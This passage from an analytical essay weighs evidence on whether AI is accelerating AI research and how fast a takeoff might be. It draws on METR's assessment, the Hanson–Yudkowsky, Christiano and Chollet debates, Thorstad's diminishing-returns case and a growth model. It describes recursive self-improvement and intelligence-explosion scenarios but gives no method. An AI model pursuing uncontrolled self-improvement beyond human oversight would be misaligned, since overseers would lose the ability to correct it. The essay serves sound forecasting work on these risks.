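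Part of this disagreement is about how much of the increase to attribute to AI. If the company bought the extra chips because AI made them worth buying, then in one sense AI caused the whole increase. How much came from the extra chips still matters for a forecast. The number of AI systems doing research can grow as fast as software improves, but chips have to be manufactured, so an acceleration that depends on more chips will weaken if supply can't keep up.

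If AI did double the pace of progress, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Suppose algorithms used to account for 60% of progress and computing for 40%. If overall progress doubles while computing grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve (200 − 40)/60, or about 2.7, times as fast as before. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour has to be multiplied by the square of that, or 4 to 9.

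Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the current figure at perhaps 10. Anthropic employees informally report about 12.

Other evidence suggests a large increase in labour, though not necessarily that large. Anthropic says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026) infers from a similar figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. This inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Thomas Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

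A month after the assessment, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

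This strengthens one premise of Eth and Davidson's argument, that software alone can still produce large gains. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because a company may need many experiments to find an algorithm that greatly reduces the computing needed for the final training run. If so, the training totals omit much of the computing that went into a model, and a fixed supply of computing could still limit the self-improvement loop.

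### Which sceptical claims the data test

METR's figures indicate that progress at Anthropic had probably begun to accelerate almost a year before Naam wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's main estimate would have to be badly wrong for the pace there not to have changed. The evidence for the industry as a whole is weaker, with an estimated speedup of 1.4 times. If METR is right, more optimistic forecasters also guessed too low. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

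Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is harder to test. A doubling of speed shows that AI now contributes a great deal, but not that the gains will sustain themselves. If a new coding agent made every researcher ten times as productive and no better agent ever followed, progress would jump, then slow again as the easy ideas ran out. A self-sustaining loop would look the same in its first year. To tell the two apart, METR or someone else would have to measure whether the pace keeps rising, and how much of any further rise is not explained by new chips and new staff.

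The same goes for r, which describes how a series of doublings speeds up or slows down, whereas METR measured one change in speed. Even with r below 1, progress can accelerate while AI takes over a growing share of the work. Once AI does all the work, that source of acceleration is gone, and r determines whether progress keeps accelerating.

Whether Lambert's forecast of nearly linear progress holds depends on the scale used to measure progress. Scores on capability indexes had risen in a roughly straight line for years while the efficiency of the underlying software grew exponentially. A bend in that line counts against his forecast if he meant index scores, but one year is a short time to judge a claim about how the trend will look in retrospect. His first condition, a closed loop, remains unmet. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important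 parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

The assessment is little evidence for or against his argument about narrow research, because the index consists of well-specified tasks, on which he expected AI to do well. METR examined less well-specified work two weeks later in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve exponentially on some measures but were weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

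These results support Lambert for now, and they fit the pattern in reinforcement learning, where gains have been largest on problems with checkable answers. A choice of research direction can't be checked against a known answer, and it may take months to find out whether it was good. But models could also learn judgement indirectly, by applying what they learn on checkable tasks to research decisions. Whether people remain the slowest part of the loop will depend largely on how well models can do this.

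## What the record has been taken to show about takeoff speed

METR measured a change of pace at one company over about a year. People have used the older cases, from Eurisko to AlphaGo Zero, to argue about the larger question of *takeoff speed*, or how fast AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

### Good's argument and the lesson of Eurisko

I. J. Good made the original argument for a fast takeoff in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

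Good's argument gives a reason to expect repeated improvement, but doesn't establish how large the steps are or how long they take. For example, the first machine might design a successor that is 10% better, the second one that is 5% better, the third 2.5%, and so on. Every machine would then be better than the last, but none would ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Yudkowsky later restated the argument as a question about returns, meaning how much more intelligence a machine gains by using what it has to improve itself.

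The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated takeoff speed on a blog in 2008. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a takeoff in which one AI system quickly outgrows everyone else. Yudkowsky thought this was likely, while Hanson expected progress to be spread across many organisations.

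Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about why Eurisko had stalled. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, but that it lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Hanson preferred Lenat's own explanation, that AI programs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge, and that people should write down common knowledge for them, as Lenat was doing in Cyc. If Lenat was right, a foom would need both a clever design and a huge stock of knowledge that takes many people years to assemble.

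Eurisko's stall could not settle the debate, because the program was short of insight, knowledge and computing power all at once. Hanson predicted that AI systems would be able to use Cyc's database well before they could use ordinary human writing. Instead, language models learned directly from ordinary writing. They needed trillions of words, so Lenat was right that knowledge matters, but people did not have to enter that knowledge by hand.

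### What AlphaGo Zero discarded

In an October 2017 essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side of his disagreement with Hanson. It played better without using any of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries. Hanson had expected such accumulated knowledge to prevent sudden gains. He had also expected AI to depend on components from many companies, but a single laboratory had built AlphaGo Zero from a simple design. Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

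Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system, in which a program can learn everything from the rules. He replied that people also had the rules and still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. Sceptics could say that the wider world contains facts that are hard to learn, but he argued that they would then have to assume AI could not quickly absorb what people already know. He wanted them to state that assumption openly, so that everyone could watch for evidence against it.

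Hanson replied that the dispute was about breadth. He agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the whole economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was one more, and its discovery was little evidence of whether a few such tools would ever be enough. Most software solves problems by combining many tools in complicated ways, and in such systems the details matter more than the overall design. He thought that progress averaged over all subjects had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

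A commenter on Hanson's reply gave the best answer to him, pointing out that AlphaGo Zero had replaced a complicated combination of tools with a simpler one. Hanson's account implies that broader ability will require more complexity. Another commenter suggested looking at the long-run trend, since AI systems that kept getting more capable without getting more complex would support Yudkowsky.

Language models have since provided much of that evidence. One general type of network, trained mainly by predicting text, can write software, translate and discuss almost any subject. That counts against Hanson's estimate of centuries and against the assumption that AI would absorb human knowledge slowly. But the models needed that knowledge, so AlphaGo Zero was a poor guide to whether AI could do without it. AlphaGo Zero could discard human games only because the rules of Go determine perfect play.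 Diplomacy also depends on people's conventions, which can't be worked out from the rules.

The record is less favourable to Yudkowsky on whether one laboratory can keep a long lead. Leela Chess Zero and KataGo, strong programs of the same kind, soon became freely available.

### Whether weaker AI would transform the world first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff will be gradual because someone will build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first, and that version will already transform the world. He counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has seen.

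Christiano also argued on economic grounds that if a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. He likewise expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it.

Humans seem to be a counterexample to smooth progress, because they have changed the world far more than chimpanzees, whose brains are fairly similar. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make each system useful. He therefore expected usefulness to rise more smoothly in AI than in evolution.

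Yudkowsky went through this case point by point in a published discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He granted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but denied that its effects would be only slightly smaller. For example, no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas had handled 10% as many transactions a year earlier. He argued that laws and slow adoption could also keep a fairly capable AI from affecting the economy much. He therefore expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI arrived that was powerful enough to ignore those obstacles.

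He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, a comparison Turing also used. A tiny increase in the number of new neutrons per neutron, from 0.999 to 1.001, makes a huge difference to the output.

But how quickly that difference appears depends on how long each generation takes. At 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles about every 700 generations. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second, but if a generation of AI improvement took a month, doubling would take 58 years. A loop that crosses the critical point would therefore produce a fast takeoff only if it went well past that point or each generation were very short.

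METR's findings fit Christiano's expectation so far, because AI has apparently sped up AI research before it could do the most important parts alone, but they do not rule out a later jump. World output has not yet doubled within a four-year period, but Yudkowsky also expected ordinary growth until late in the process, so present growth figures fit both views. Their disagreement was also partly one of degree, since Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

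### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

The AI researcher François Chollet predicted an outright plateau. In his 2012 essay *The Singularity is not coming*, he wrote that the intelligence of a self-improving AI would "stagnate soon enough, rather than explode". His evidence was that science had advanced linearly even though the number of scientists had grown exponentially. In a 2017 essay, he added that physics had achieved about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000. His explanation, which he repeated in the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, was that when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

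Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had claimed that self-improving systems never grow exponentially in practice, and Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has done so. The example refutes the general claim, but it doesn't show a fast takeoff, because the economy has taken decades to double.

Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science had been roughly linear, but blamed this on the way people organise it. He argued that human groups combine their efforts badly, citing Garry Kasparov's win against thousands of chess players who were choosing their moves together online. He also accepted that bottlenecks exist, and guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only fiftyfold, because experiments would still take time. The two therefore differed mainly over the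 size of the bottlenecks, which neither had measured.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad made the most detailed argument from diminishing returns against an intelligence explosion. He argued that its defenders need very fast growth to continue for a long time and haven't given enough reason to expect that. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

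Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years until recently, but by 2014 each unit of research effort achieved only an eighteenth as much as in 1971. He also stresses bottlenecks, since a program that can speed up nine-tenths of its work without limit, but not the last tenth, can never run more than ten times as fast.

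A reply to the fishing argument is that AI progress could increase the number of researchers as well as use up ideas. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows how this works in a standard economic model:

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is how efficiently AI systems use computing power, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in proportion to A. The rate of improvement is then proportional to

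A^(1 + λ − β)

so percentage growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the percentage growth rate by 23%. With β = 1, each doubling lowers it by 13%. Thorstad can therefore be right that ideas are getting harder to find without its following that growth will slow. This is the same condition as Eth and Davidson's *r* being above 1, and the estimates of *r* don't settle it.

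The same paper supports Thorstad on another point. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time, as in Bostrom's model, only if the time for one round of improvement shrinks towards zero. Real rounds involve training and experiments, which take time. But ruling out this mathematical singularity does little to rule out a fast takeoff. If each round took three months and multiplied capability by 2, then 4, then 8, then 16, capability would be 1,024 times higher after a year.

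Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and takes this as a sign that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. But Elo ratings are logarithmic in the odds of winning, so the same results can look like diminishing returns in ratings and increasing returns in odds. In Jones's Hex experiments, a steady rating gain for each tenfold increase in computing power meant that the odds of winning grew slightly faster than computing power did.

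This weakens the evidence from ratings, but it does not show that intelligence grows as fast as winning odds. Thorstad notes that transistor counts rose 33 million times in 50 years, and few would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. To predict takeoff speed, researchers need to measure how much an AI system contributes to further AI research, and game ratings do not measure that.

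### From superhuman play to no barrier at human level

Yudkowsky also argued in his reply to Chollet that the best human performance is no guide to what a machine can do. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which reinvented Go alone and then beat the best players, something he said no human could do.

Games provide strong evidence that human level is not a special point in a program's improvement. Backgammon, chess and Go programs all passed the best players and kept improving. They could do so because the rules decide who wins, without reference to how well people play. When a program learns by imitating people, as AlphaStar did at first, their skill can limit it. The inference therefore holds best where the feedback does not come from human judgement.

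The record also provides little evidence about takeoff speed. Chess programs took decades to go from weak club play to beating the world champion. Go was much faster, although in a discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. The 2026 mathematics results extend the case beyond games, but only to another subject where answers can be checked exactly. The case would be much stronger if AI systems also surpassed the best people at choosing research projects or running organisations, and weaker if they stayed close to the best human level in such work for years while still improving at mathematics.

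### From levelling curves in games to levelling in general

Almost every rating curve in these games flattened, but this is weak evidence that AI as a whole will do the same, because the curves flattened for different reasons. Strehl's backgammon network was probably close to perfect play. Some Hex networks were too small, KataGo's learning steps were too large, and chess ratings compress when most games end in draws. Only nearness to perfect play is a limit in principle, and that limit is set by the game, so it doesn't show how far an AI system could improve elsewhere.

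The evidence for levelling off is better outside games. Thorstad recalls a model from 1960 that fitted past population growth and predicted an infinite world population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations expects the population to level off at around 11 billion. Any physical process must slow eventually, including AI progress. Yudkowsky replies that a limit can still be very high, just as a supernova's heat is finite but lethal.

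The useful question is how far above human ability progress would level off. If successive changes of training method at several laboratories each took more effort and brought smaller gains, that would be evidence that the limit was near. A plateau under any one method would be little evidence of this if new methods kept bringing similar gains for similar effort.

### From exact verifiers to open-ended work

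Many of the recent gains in coding relied on tests that, like game rules and proof checkers, give quick, exact results. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that these gains do not show that models are improving at everything self-improvement requires. He describes a study that gave AI agents research questions from papers submitted to a 2026 conference but not yet published, and had human researchers grade the results. The agents could set up experiments, but they responded poorly to feedback and persisted with approaches that were clearly failing.

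This is direct evidence of a gap between checkable and open-ended work, though only for the models in the study. Researchers who had already answered a question in their own way may also have undervalued other approaches. And some AI research is checkable. AlphaEvolve, for example, found faster code for training Gemini. The gap matters for takeoff speed only to the extent that progress depends on work machines can't check.

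Repeating the study with newer models, and with graders who do not know which work is human and which is AI, would test the inference directly. If models trained mainly on checkable problems also got better at choosing hypotheses and abandoning bad ones, their gains on those problems would be better evidence of progress in research as a whole. The inference would be doubtful if their mathematics scores kept rising but their research judgement did not improve. According to Salvaggio, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in November 2026 that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, so an early test is due soon.

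### From a stalled recipe to a stalled field

A stalled method is weak evidence that its field has stalled. AI research went on after Eurisko, Samuel's program, KnightCap's self-play and the first text-only self-training loops all stalled.

How long a plateau lasts also matters for takeoff speed. KataGo's stall lasted about four weeks, but some 25 years passed between Samuel's report of a plateau and TD-Gammon. A takeoff with four waits that long would take about a century.

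AI systems that do research might shorten such waits by trying far more ideas. They would help less if the obstacle was a lack of computing power, which probably explains part of the long gap between Samuel and TD-Gammon. In these cases, people made nearly all the changes that ended the stalls, and people chose the tasks and scoring even for AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Researchers could record how long each stall lasts, who ends it and how much extra computing power that takes. A fast takeoff would become more likely if AI systems began ending stalls by themselves, sooner each time and without more chips. It would become less likely if many laboratories with plenty of AI researchers and computing power spent years changing their methods without getting past the same level.
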